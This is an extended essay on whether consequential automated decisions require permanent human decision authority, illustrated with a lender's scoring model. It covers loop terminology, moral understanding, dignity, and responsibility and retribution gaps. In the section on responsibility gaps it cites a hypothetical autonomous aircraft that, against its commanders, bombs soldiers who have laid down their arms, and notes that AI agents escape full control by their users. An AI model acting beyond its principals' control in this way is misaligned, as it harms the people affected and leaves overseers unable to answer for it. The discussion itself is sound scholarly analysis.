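# Whether consequential automated decisions require permanent human decision authority

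## What does it mean for a human to keep the authority to decide?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people that a clerk, manager, doctor or judge would otherwise make. Lenders use it to grant or refuse credit, employers to screen applicants, and welfare agencies to check claims, while some courts consult risk scores when they set bail or pass sentence. People have long argued about whether humans should have the final say over such systems. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tasioulas, 2023) traces one version of the argument to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who held in 1976 that computers should not take over certain human functions, however capable they became. Lawmakers have since adopted parts of this idea. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Canada's federal government requires a human to make the final decision when an automated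 system falls into the top two of its impact levels. European law gives people a qualified right not to face certain fully automated decisions.

The dispute concerns consequential decisions, meaning those that significantly affect someone's money, liberty, health, work, safety or legal position. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that has applied since 2018, draws a similar line around decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The legal scholar Aziz Huq examines that provision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Tasioulas suggests that traffic lights probably fall outside the line, and a prison sentence plainly falls inside it. Other cases are less clear. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that decisions too small to matter individually, such as the ranking of posts on a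 social network, can matter a great deal collectively.

### A lender with five loan officers

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month, or 500 on each of twenty working days. It has five loan officers and a scoring model, a program that uses past loans to estimate how likely each applicant is to default. If the officers handle every application, each officer gets 100 a day, which allows 4.8 minutes per application in an eight-hour day without breaks.

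*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the lender's case, the model predicts that an applicant has a 7% chance of default. The board's rule is to lend below 8%, so the prediction becomes a recommendation to lend. A person or a program then decides to make the loan, and a payment system releases the money. The distinction matters because the lender can hand the prediction to software and keep the decision, or hand over both.

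### Four powers

People who defend human authority do not always mean the same power. In the strict sense, decision authority means choosing the outcome. A loan officer with this authority can lend, refuse, or offer half the sum, and that choice stands. An officer who only approves or rejects a model's proposals has less power, because options the model did not propose, such as a half-sized loan, are never considered. A reviewer acts after the applicant has been told the decision. The reviewer may be able to reverse it, or may only notice that the model keeps getting self-employed people wrong and ask for a repair. Whoever is accountable for the result has to explain it to a regulator or a court, but may never have seen the application.

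Economists have long divided decisions this way. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, distinguished initiating a proposal, ratifying it, implementing it and monitoring the performance of the people involved. They argued that where managers do not bear most of the gains and losses from their choices, organisations survive partly by having different people ratify and monitor decisions from those who initiate and implement them. Approving what others drew up is therefore a normal way to exercise authority, and company boards do it all the time. The lender's process is new in that a program initiates the proposals, 500 times a day.

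Some demands for human authority leave unclear which power humans would keep. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) calls for humans to keep "final say or review" over credit, health care, employment and criminal justice. At the lender, final say would mean that officers decide 500 applications a day, while review could mean that one officer looks at the few whose applicants complain. The Canadian rule is clearer because it gives a human the final decision. *AllotNet* (2026), which concerns software for allocating humanitarian aid, has a rule specifically about refusals. The system may line up cases for a person to look at, but it may not reject anyone on its own. A lender that adopted only the ban on machine refusals could let the model grant loans by itself and send every proposed refusal to an officer. If the model proposed refusing three in ten applicants, each officer would have 30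 cases a day and sixteen minutes for each.

A person can hold the power to decide without exercising it. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. An officer with 4.8 minutes who accepts whatever the model proposes still has formal authority, but real authority lies with the model and the people who built it. UK law tries to cover such cases by treating a decision as fully automated where there is "no meaningful human involvement". *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) sets out this test and the criticism that it invites token involvement.

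### Answering for a decision

"Someone must answer for it" can mean at least three things. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Moral responsibility is being a fitting target of praise or blame for what one did. Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm, and it can exist even if no one behaved badly.

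Accountability, liability and blame for a decision can easily fall on different parties. Suppose a lender refuses a nurse a loan because a credit agency has confused her record with a stranger's. The lender's credit director has to account for the refusal to the regulator, despite never having heard of the nurse. The lender may owe her compensation under a rule that does not require fault. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. When nobody does but blame still seems fitting, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.

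Bovens defines accountability as an actor, possibly an organisation, accounting for its conduct after the fact. The actor must be able to suffer consequences but need not have decided the case in person. Engin and colleagues also emphasise consequences when they separate accountability from answerability. Engineers can make a system answerable by logging and auditing its outputs, but accountability needs a human or an institution that others can sanction, remove or overrule.

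### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The usual vocabulary for dividing work between people and machines speaks of a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list three approaches. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the machine decides while a person monitors and can step in. A human in command, or above the loop, sets the purpose, the limits and the conditions for shutdown, and does not handle single decisions. (Some financial regulators have scales of their own.)

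Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that writers use terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely, and they define them instead by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if no decision comes out without their contribution, and on the loop if decisions come out anyway unless they act. The lender can tell which arrangement it has by asking what would happen on a day when all five officers were ill. If the officers are in the loop, 500 applicants would wait; if they are on the loop, the applicants would get answers that nobody had looked at. Giving officers an hour to veto a decision puts them on the loop, even though it may feel much like requiring their approval.

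| Arrangement | Who settles an application | What the officers do | Who sets the cut-off and can shut the model down | Who answers to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | An officer, on the model's proposal | Accept or change all 500 proposals a day | The board | The credit director |
| Human on the loop | The model, unless an officer overrides it | Watch the decisions and override some, replacing the model's answer with their own | The board | The credit director |
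| Human in command | The model | Nothing in single cases before the answer goes out; they may sample old ones | The board | The credit director |

Even careful writers use these terms differently. Baum and Laux count setting limits in advance as on-the-loop control, provided that people keep inspecting the results and revising the limits, whereas the Commission lists command separately. Baum and Laux also insist that an approval gate can be worthless. An officer who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but oversees nothing, and an attentive officer on the loop may protect applicants better.

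So "did a human decide?" is often a poor question. People chose the lender's training data, what its model predicts and the 8% cut-off, so every refusal involves human judgment. Huq concludes that claims to a human decision are better understood as claims about when humans are involved, since they are always involved at some point. *The right to human decision* adds that deciders who combine human and machine will further blur the line between human and machine decisions.

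### Permanent and temporary requirements

A requirement for human authority is temporary if it lapses once machines meet a stated standard, and permanent if it would still hold when machines decided as well as people or better. We can tell which kind a requirement is by asking whether it would still apply to a machine that matches or beats human deciders on every measured outcome. We will call this the better-machine case. At the lender, the model would approve fewer bad loans than the officers do, reject fewer people who would have repaid, treat different groups of applicants more evenly and reply sooner.

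One reason for leaving the officers in charge is that the model misreads the income of self-employed people. That reason depends on machine error, so it no longer applies in the thought experiment where the machine is better. Another reason is that someone who is about to lose the chance of a home should have another person weigh the matter. This may still apply, because it depends on who decides. It may also be a bad reason, since from the thought experiment we can conclude only that better performance by the machine would not answer it.

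Legal scholars have debated the same case with judges instead of loan officers. Eugene Volokh proposed a test that a machine passes if its judgments persuade a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' do. Volokh thought that the only obstacle to using a machine that passed would be an irrational attachment to the familiar. Tasioulas, who reports the proposal, replies that how a court reaches its judgment can have value apart from the result.

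Many writers mix the two kinds of ground. Solove and Matsumi (2024) say that algorithms are not yet ready for the emotional and moral side of decisions about people, and might never be. Both "not yet" and "might never" describe a temporary requirement, though the second sounds permanent. "Might never" is a forecast about ability, so the requirement would last only as long as machines fell short. Such a requirement could outlast everyone now alive and still be temporary, because permanence depends on the ground for a requirement rather than its duration.

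The phrase "every outcome anyone measures" also needs care. Tasioulas objects that Cass Sunstein's case for bail algorithms considers only the risk that a defendant will abscond or reoffend, when a judge also weighs the gravity of the charge, the strength of the evidence and the effect on the defendant's dependants. An algorithm that does better than judges on those two risks might do worse when the other factors are included. This is a serious objection to the comparison, but a fuller comparison could meet it, at least for factors that somebody can measure. To that extent, it belongs with the temporary reasons.

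### Four positions

The most demanding position is that a human must decide each case for some kinds of decisions, and that this requirement should be permanent. Engin and colleagues defend it for government decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance, however good the machine's output is. They think human-written rules are not enough for these decisions because a human has to be present in the act of deciding.

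Others would keep humans in charge until there is evidence that machines decide well enough. Volokh's test is one such standard. The lender, for example, might run its model alongside the officers for two years and drop the approval requirement if the model does better.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that people must always authorise and revise the purposes and standards that govern a system, but that machines can take over checking and execution after validation. The lender's board would keep the authority to set and change the cut-off, but no officer would need to see individual applications.

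On the remaining view, humans have no special claim to decide. Huq finds no general justification for a right to a human decision and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", though he would keep machines out of decisions that call for ethical judgment. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. People who hold this view and people who think human authority should be temporary could both let a machine decide once it is shown to be better, but they disagree about who should decide while the evidence is still unclear.

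### What the usual reasons would have to show

Defenders of human authority over individual cases usually appeal to moral weight, accountability or uncertainty. To justify a permanent requirement, a reason must still hold when a machine makes better decisions than people do. It must also support giving a human the power to settle each case. If it supports only later review or human control of the rules, a lender could still remove its loan officers from decisions on applications.

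The argument from moral weight starts from how deeply a refusal can affect someone's life. Its defenders would have to show that a serious decision requires a decision-maker who understands how serious it is, and that this understanding matters even when it doesn't improve the outcome.

Anyone who defends human decision authority on grounds of accountability would have to show that nobody can properly answer for a refusal of credit unless a person made the decision. The obvious counterexample is a credit director who could choose the model, monitor its results and lose their job over them, so a defender needs to explain what this director lacks.

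Suppose the model correctly gives each of a hundred applicants a 7% chance of default. About seven will default. Better data might help identify some of them, but who defaults depends partly on events that have not happened yet, such as an employer closing or a marriage ending. Uncertainty that no further data or better model would remove is irreducible, and the officers face it just as the model does. The model's inability to know who will default is therefore not enough to justify leaving the decision to a person. The claim that people judge better under such uncertainty rests on skill, so it fails in the better-machine case. A defender of human authority needs another reason why a person should decide when nobody can know the outcome.

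## Does a morally serious decision need a decider who understands what is at stake?

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers should not do certain jobs, including those of judges and psychotherapists. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by turning a user's statements back into questions, and he was dismayed that some psychiatrists wanted to treat patients with such programs. He also recalled a debate with John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research. McCarthy asked what a judge knows that we could not tell a computer and answered that there was nothing, but Weizenbaum thought the question itself was obscene.

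Weizenbaum argued, roughly, that a judge understands a defendant partly because the judge has also been a child, fallen ill, lost people and expected to die. A computer, however intelligent, has not lived such a life. He thought that passing judgment on a person requires this kind of understanding, so nobody should give the task to a computer. He admitted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct verdict, but he thought it would do so on grounds that no human being should accept, so a better record would not have changed his mind. He did not really explain why the grounds should matter so much to the defendant once the verdict is right, and later philosophers have tried to fill that gap.

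### Judgment without a rulebook

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could never answer, and they proposed two candidates. One, as set out in the blog essay *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015), is that a weapon can exercise moral judgment only if someone can write moral judgment down as a complete set of principles. Since nobody can do that, the argument goes, a weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

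Philosophers such as John McDowell support the middle step. He held that however subtle a set of rules is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically would strike us as wrong. For example, a lender that refuses anyone whose income fell by a third last year will refuse a nurse just back from maternity leave. If it adds an exception for maternity leave, it will still refuse a man who took the year off to look after his dying father.

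But the first step looks false. A machine-learning system extracts patterns from large numbers of examples without anyone writing out its principles, and Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a machine might acquire moral principles in the same way. The lender's scoring model already works like this, although it has learned to predict who repays, not who deserves a loan. A learned system still runs on code, but McDowell was talking about principles that a person could state and apply, and the millions of numerical settings inside a neural network are not principles of that kind.

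In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) raises a version of the worry that learning does not so easily remove. An algorithm pursues a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters. If it is told to avoid making people cry, it will make the wrong decision about vaccinating children. A learned system has a proxy too, because somebody chose what it should predict or imitate. Still, a bad proxy does harm by producing bad decisions, and in the better-machine case the machine makes fewer of those than people do. But if nobody can write down what a good moral decision is, it is hard to be sure that anyone has measured whether the machine's decisions are better.

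### Right answers without the right reasons

Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who is slow and picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a weapon with no moral judgment that picks the wrong target 5% of the time. In a thousand attacks each, the soldier would make 200 wrongful attacks and the weapon 50. This difference is a reason to doubt that an army should prefer the soldier.

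Purves, Jenkins and Strawser take this point seriously, and their second objection is meant to answer it. They argue that someone who kills in war should do so for the reasons that make the killing legitimate. A machine does not act for moral reasons, so there is something wrong with letting it kill, even if it hits only the targets a good soldier would have hit. They ask us to imagine a sociopath who obeys every rule of war but is unmoved by the deaths he causes, and a racist who kills only legitimate targets but does so out of hatred. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either to fight.

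The racist may be a less useful example than the sociopath. Suppose a loan officer who dislikes immigrants refuses an immigrant whom any fair officer would also have refused. The refusal is correct, but the officer has behaved badly by acting on a bad reason. A scoring model doesn't act out of dislike, though its results may still be discriminatory, which is a different complaint. The sociopath is more like a machine, but much of our unease about him comes from doubt about what he will do next, and in the better-machine case we assume there is no such doubt.

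Critics have also questioned the comparison with an ideal soldier. In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, Young (2022) argues that deploying autonomous weapons can be morally preferable because soldiers do not always act as they ideally should. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, thinks the argument from right reasons is unsound.

For me the most troubling reply comes from the people on the wrong end of the errors.

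Suppose the officers wrongly refuse 25 of the day's 500 applicants and the model would wrongly refuse 10. The lender could tell the 25 that the person who turned them down understood what a home meant to them, but few would probably take comfort in that. The 10 refused by the model would also have a complaint, since an officer might have lent to some of them. It is not clear why their complaint should outweigh those of the 25.

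Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hold that autonomous weapons' inability to act for moral reasons always counts against using them, but that a large enough moral improvement over human soldiers could outweigh this objection. They therefore don't call for an absolute ban. On their view, the lender would always have a reason to keep its officers, but other reasons might always outweigh it, so a permanent objection to automation doesn't establish a permanent requirement for human decision authority.

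### Judges who could end up in the dock

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson care more about whether a decider could be judged in turn than about what it understands. In 2019 they argued that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment in the same way. A juror who convicts a neighbour could one day stand trial before that neighbour. A machine cannot stand trial or go to prison, so in their view it should not judge. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, say this reason would hold even if machines became "demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense". They add that the possibility of changing places encourages mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

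Their argument directly addresses the case where machines decide better than people, and it does not depend on forecasts of what machines will be able to do. But it relies on judges being vulnerable to their own rulings, and they often have little to fear. A well-paid judge, for example, is unlikely to be charged with stealing food. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, raises the deeper objection that the ideal matters because of the ends it serves, which a system of AI judges might achieve by other means. We want human judges to be subject to their own rulings partly because people with power over others are tempted to abuse it, and a machine with no interests of its own might need different restraints.

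Mercy is harder to deal with. If mercy is leniency that no rule requires, a program that shortened sentences under stated conditions would only be applying another rule, and Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would be right almost by definition. Yet a legal system can allow for mercy without having a person decide every case. Presidents and governors pardon people whom a court has already sentenced, and a state could keep that power of review whether a person or a program did the sentencing.

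The argument also fits courts much better than banks, because it draws on democratic equality and a loan officer does not judge applicants in the role of a fellow citizen.

### Does moral understanding require feeling?

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. Véliz argues that neither such a creature nor an algorithm can be a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and be fittingly praised or blamed. In her view, acting for moral reasons requires caring about what happens to others, and caring requires some idea of what harm is like. Only a being that has felt pleasure and pain has that idea, and algorithms feel nothing. On this account, when a robot offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, the stranger's aching arms trigger an instruction but give the robot no moral reason to help.

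Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disputes that understanding requires feeling. A being without experiences could still know that pain is bad, that people in pain want it to stop, and which acts cause it, and it could act on that knowledge. People understand harms they have never felt. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters to another person, and many people think it wrong to hurt an octopus although nobody knows what an octopus feels. Véliz answers that people need not have felt every pain but must have felt some. Semler replies that defenders of this requirement must explain what having felt pain adds if a being already has the relevant knowledge.

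Véliz and Semler also interpret the evidence about psychopaths differently. Véliz cites psychopaths as intelligent people who cannot appreciate morality because they lack moral emotions. Semler suggests that they may be moral agents who behave badly, or that broader problems with rational self-control explain their moral failings. Semler grants that the positive case for moral understanding without feeling is partly speculative, since nothing that exists today has it.

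Even if Véliz is right, barring machines from settling serious matters requires a further premise, that only a moral agent may settle them. Ordinary institutions routinely ignore that premise. In 1969 the United States drew birth dates from a glass jar to set the order in which it would draft young men for the Vietnam War. Points systems help to rank patients for donor kidneys, and formulas set child support. A benefits clerk who compares a family's savings with a legal limit is a moral agent, but we would object if she let her feelings about the family decide the claim.

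People who understood the stakes chose the lottery and wrote the formula, which supports keeping humans in command but not having an officer settle each application. A defender of human decision authority might say instead that some decisions are unsuitable for formulas, and criminal sentencing is a good candidate. But the usual complaint about fixed sentences is that they ignore differences between offenders, and a machine that took those differences into account better than judges do would not be open to that complaint. Semler makes a related point that if a robot judge could be a moral agent without consciousness, anyone who still objected to it would have to explain what consciousness contributes to sentencing.

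### Respect for the person decided about

According to the argument from dignity, a decider who makes a grave decision about people respects them only by recognising them as people whose lives matter. Machines do not recognise anyone in this way, so on this view a machine that makes a grave decision about someone wrongs them by disrespecting them, even when the decision is correct.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins admit in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics of autonomous weapons have had difficulty explaining why a combatant killed by a machine should have more to complain of than one killed by a person. They argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human agents, and that machines cannot understand the value of a human life. This may work for soldiers, but loan applicants have not given up any comparable right to loan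 officers.

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh uses the appeal to respect to argue for automated decisions. Human officials come with biases, he argues, but we could build robots to administer the law without any, and deploying them would perfect the rule of law. Someone who has dealt with a prejudiced official may well find impersonal treatment more respectful.

Respect might also consist in something other than being recognised by the decider. In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham ask whether the people subject to a system could reasonably endorse it, given its reliability, the stakes, how its burdens are distributed and whether it holds people responsible for things they can't control. They add that people need information about decisions that shape their lives. In one of their cases, Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her apartment after an accident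 left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. A screening product called CrimSAFE reported a disqualifying criminal record without giving the date, nature or outcome of any charge. Mikhail had no convictions. The apartment manager, who knew none of these details, accepted the report's conclusion and turned him away.

A human made that decision, and it is hard to see any respect in it, so having a human decider is not enough for respect. Whether a human decider is necessary depends on which account of respect we accept. A better machine could meet the conditions that Rubel and colleagues set, if the institution using it explained its decisions and corrected its records. It could not meet a requirement that the decider recognize the person, but anyone who sets that requirement has to explain why the recognition must come from the decider, when the people who designed the process might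 already have shown it.

The choice of decider can also express disrespect. If a bank has an officer decide rich customers' cases and a program decide poor customers' cases, the poor customers have reason to feel insulted. They have less reason if the bank uses the program for everyone because it makes fewer mistakes.

### How long would the lack last?

Several of these arguments still apply if machines make better decisions than people, because a machine could do so without having feelings or moral reasons. They hold only as long as machines lack these, so they are not necessarily permanent. Véliz's reason, for example, would still apply to a model that outperformed the loan officers without feeling anything, but not to one that could feel.

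Writers also differ on what machines lack. For Véliz it is sentience, and for Weizenbaum it is a human life. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, give empathy as an example of what people expect robots to lack. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson wanted judges who could stand trial, and in their 2019 article they accept that the legal system will therefore be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Even Weizenbaum wavered. He wrote that computers would always be alien to human concerns, but also that we should not *now* give them tasks that demand wisdom, since we do not *now* know how to make them wise.

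Some philosophers think machines could never understand what is at stake. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say that if their view of moral judgment is right, it holds for every future machine. Véliz suggests more tentatively that feeling may require a biological body, with a racing heart and goose bumps, but she allows that machines may one day resemble us so closely that caution is warranted.

On the other side, Philosophical Disquisitions warns that claims about what artificial intelligence cannot do in principle tend to hold up poorly, and notes that a computer might one day emulate a whole human brain. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a generally intelligent and good machine would have to make its own moral judgments, so developers who want such a machine are already committed to trying to build one that does. Véliz's 2021 claim that you cannot persuade an algorithm by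 giving it good reasons has also dated, since language models now routinely change an answer when a user supplies a reason, and decline some requests on moral grounds. She could reply that this is only behaviour, which a zombie would also show.

That reply could make the requirement for a human decider permanent in practice, though. If no behaviour could show that a machine feels, the requirement might continue even after machines had begun to feel, because nobody could prove that they had.

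A defender could avoid all this by saying that the decider must be human, no matter what machines come to understand. No advance in machines would defeat that claim. But the defender could then no longer appeal to understanding, feeling and moral reasons, which made the arguments attractive, and would need another explanation of why being human matters.

### What people think of machines making moral decisions

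Many people suspect that machines lack something a moral decision needs. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested this in nine studies, published as *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). The first six found an aversion to machines making morally significant decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. In statistical analyses, participants' belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel accounted for at least part of this aversion. In the fifth and sixth studies, the aversion appeared even when the decisions had good outcomes.

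The last three studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* tested ways to reduce this aversion. One limited the machine to giving advice, another made it seem more capable of experience, and the third made it seem more expert. Some of these changes showed promise, but the paper concludes that the aversion is difficult to eliminate.

Later experiments on related questions have more mixed results. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* describes two experiments in which a car had to sacrifice either one pedestrian or its driver to save two other pedestrians. Participants found the choices less permissible overall when an AI made them than when a human driver did. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants. People expected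 artificial advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to harm one person for the greater good, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned that way. Some of the distrust may therefore come from what people expect a machine to recommend rather than from its lack of a mind.

People do not always reject a machine's moral advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* randomised 658 participants to three conditions and asked whether they preferred an AI's advice on ethical dilemmas to a human expert's. In the pilot, participants had preferred the AI's advice about 60% of the time. But taking advice is different from handing over the decision, which is what participants were reacting to in most of Bigman and Gray's studies.

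These findings don't show whether the participants are right. The argument that machines should not sentence people because machines cannot feel is no stronger for being popular. Majorities once disliked the idea of women as judges. Public aversion can still justify introducing automated decisions slowly, because if people despise a court, witnesses may stay away and losing parties may refuse to comply. Feeling humiliated is also a harm in itself, so a full comparison between the loan officers and the model would have to count it. If the model made fewer mistakes but left applicants feeling worse, the lender would have to weigh one against the other. If applicants later got used to the model, that reason for keeping the officers would weaken.

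## Must a human decide so that someone can answer for the result?

A machine that decides better than people will still sometimes be wrong, and anyone it wrongs may want somebody to answer for the mistake. Many defenders of human authority think that only a human decider can guarantee that somebody will. Philosophers have mostly treated this as a problem of blame, because a machine that learns may do harm without anyone being at fault.

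### How a learning machine can leave nobody to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the common view that we can fairly blame people for a result only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose otherwise. For ordinary machines, we can usually use this standard to decide whom to blame. Someone who burns their house down with a candle that worked normally is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault because no user could have expected that.

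Matthias then imagines an office tower lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Nobody gave the lift a bad instruction. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted the delay. There may be a mathematical proof that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control over what the machine did to take the blame for it.

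The lender's model is a weaker example than the lift if the lender trains it once, tests it and doesn't update it afterwards. Testing could show that the model misreads the incomes of self-employed people, but not which future applicants it will get wrong, so part of the problem remains.

Matthias wanted morality and law to find a new way of dealing with the responsibility gap. He did not conclude that a person should check every decision. One of his examples was a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, and he pointed out that if an expert could check every result, nobody would need the program.

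In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) drew a harsher conclusion about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He argues that no one could fairly be tried for this war crime. The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and in any case they built a machine whose choices they cannot predict. The commander did not control the choice either. Trying the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer punishment. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but are not fit to be punished for them. He thinks a just war requires someone who can bear responsibility for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

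Sparrow's defence of the commander depends on the weapon being autonomous in a strong sense. If the weapon is only unpredictable, he accepts that the commander is as responsible as one who fires artillery knowing that some shells will land off target. The lender's model seems more like artillery, because it estimates a chance of default and has no aims of its own. Even on Sparrow's account, then, the people who deploy it may be responsible for what it does. AI agents that plan and act for themselves are closer to Sparrow's autonomous aircraft. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that no user, developer or deployer has complete control over such an agent, which makes it hard to blame any one of them.

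### When people want someone to punish

Victims may want a culprit punished as well as compensation. Danaher (2016) argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that the wish for punishment is much harder to satisfy when a robot does the harm. He cites psychological experiments suggesting that people want punishment to match how blameworthy the offender is. A robot probably cannot deserve blame. Its makers often neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it, and any blame they do deserve may be spread thinly across a large team. People will therefore look for someone to punish and find no fitting target, a mismatch Danaher calls a retribution gap.

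Danaher raises an awkward objection to his own argument. People who believe in retribution think the guilty should get what they deserve. If nobody is guilty, nobody escapes deserved punishment, so it is unclear what these people have to complain about. Danaher answers that the frustrated wish to punish can still do damage, because people may pick a scapegoat or lose faith in courts that find no one to convict.

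The objection is stronger when the model makes fewer mistakes than the officers. Suppose that carelessness explains five of the officers' 25 wrongful refusals a day, and that someone deserves blame for those five. Switching to the model would reduce the total to ten, though perhaps nobody would deserve blame for any of them. It would be odd to keep the officers, and accept 15 more wrongful refusals a day, just to have someone to blame.

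### Tracking and tracing

If the gap comes from a loss of control, we need to know what kind of control would close it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first, which they call tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Their example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

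A lending model could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model has learned that people who applied at three in the morning defaulted more often in the past. The lender wants to know who can afford to repay, and a nurse who applies after a night shift can afford it as well as anyone. To check for tracking, the lender could test whether the model's answer would change if her finances changed, and stay the same if only the hour changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system without the right kind of responsiveness is not under meaningful human control, however efficient it is. So a model could beat the officers on every measured outcome and still fail this condition.

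Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position both to understand what it can do and to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. At the lender, the data scientists may know that the model is unreliable for self-employed people but assume that the credit director is dealing with it. The director accepts responsibility for refusals but believes the model works for everyone. None of them meets both requirements, so if a self-employed plumber is wrongly refused, the refusal can't be traced to a suitable person.

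The obvious fix is to teach the director what the model gets wrong. Adding an officer to approve each application would not solve the problem unless the officer also understood the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that someone can control an outcome without being close to it in space or time. They disagree with critics of autonomous weapons who want a person to approve each attack shortly before it happens. Like Baum and Laux, they also say that having a human in the loop is not enough.

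Both conditions are about control, but a lender can control a model and still use it badly. If the board had its model designed to target desperate borrowers, and the model worked as designed, the board would be in control and fully to blame.

### Is there a gap at all?

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that a commander who does not control each attack can still control the risk of harm. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if they could give an order with which the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations and without which it would occur in none of them.

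Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who could have avoided the risk by not deploying the weapon. The lender's board cannot avoid wrongful refusals by leaving the model off, because the officers would then decide and would wrongly refuse some applicants too. But we can apply the claim to a narrower outcome, the rate of wrongful refusals, which the board does control. The rate is about 2% (10 in 500) if the board uses the model and 5% if it leaves the work to the officers. Applicants can therefore ask the board why it settled for 2% when more testing might have brought it down to 1%.

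Matthias anticipated a similar argument in a footnote, where he wrote that a statistic about reliability does not guarantee that a machine won't err, and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. He has a point, because the plumber wants to know about his own refusal and the board controlled only the error rate. Still, a government that raises a speed limit does not choose who will die on the roads, and few of us would accept that as an excuse for the extra deaths.

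Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap also makes the gap smaller than it may seem. He suggests that a gap exists when something that can act but cannot bear responsibility does a thing for which nobody is responsible, but for which a human would have been responsible if they had done it. Suppose a careful loan officer refuses an applicant who would have repaid. We would usually call that an honest mistake and not blame the officer. If a model makes the same mistake on the same evidence and nobody is to blame, that is usually not a gap under this definition, because we would not have blamed a human either.

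*The Start Button Problem* (2025) defends a simpler reply. It argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon could have chosen not to, so the commander had control and we can blame them for what follows. This seems too broad, because choosing to start something makes a person blameworthy only for risks they knew about or should have found out about. If a car's well-maintained brakes fail without warning, we don't blame the driver for the crash, even though the driver chose to start the car.

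Others deny that the technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes his approach as corrective and forward-looking. The plumber could get a lot from this approach, including an explanation and a repaired model. But it wouldn't identify anyone to blame for the original refusal, so people who think blame matters for its own sake will say the gap remains.

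### Paying without blame

The law has long made people pay for harms that were not their fault. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Under strict liability, whoever runs a risky activity pays for certain harms however careful they were. Danaher thinks that a combination of the two, perhaps with social insurance funds, could deal with the compensation problem. The usual test in negligence requires the victim to show that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, which is hard with a system that learns. Strict liability removes that requirement. (Vicarious liability would need some stretching, since a scoring model is not an employee.)

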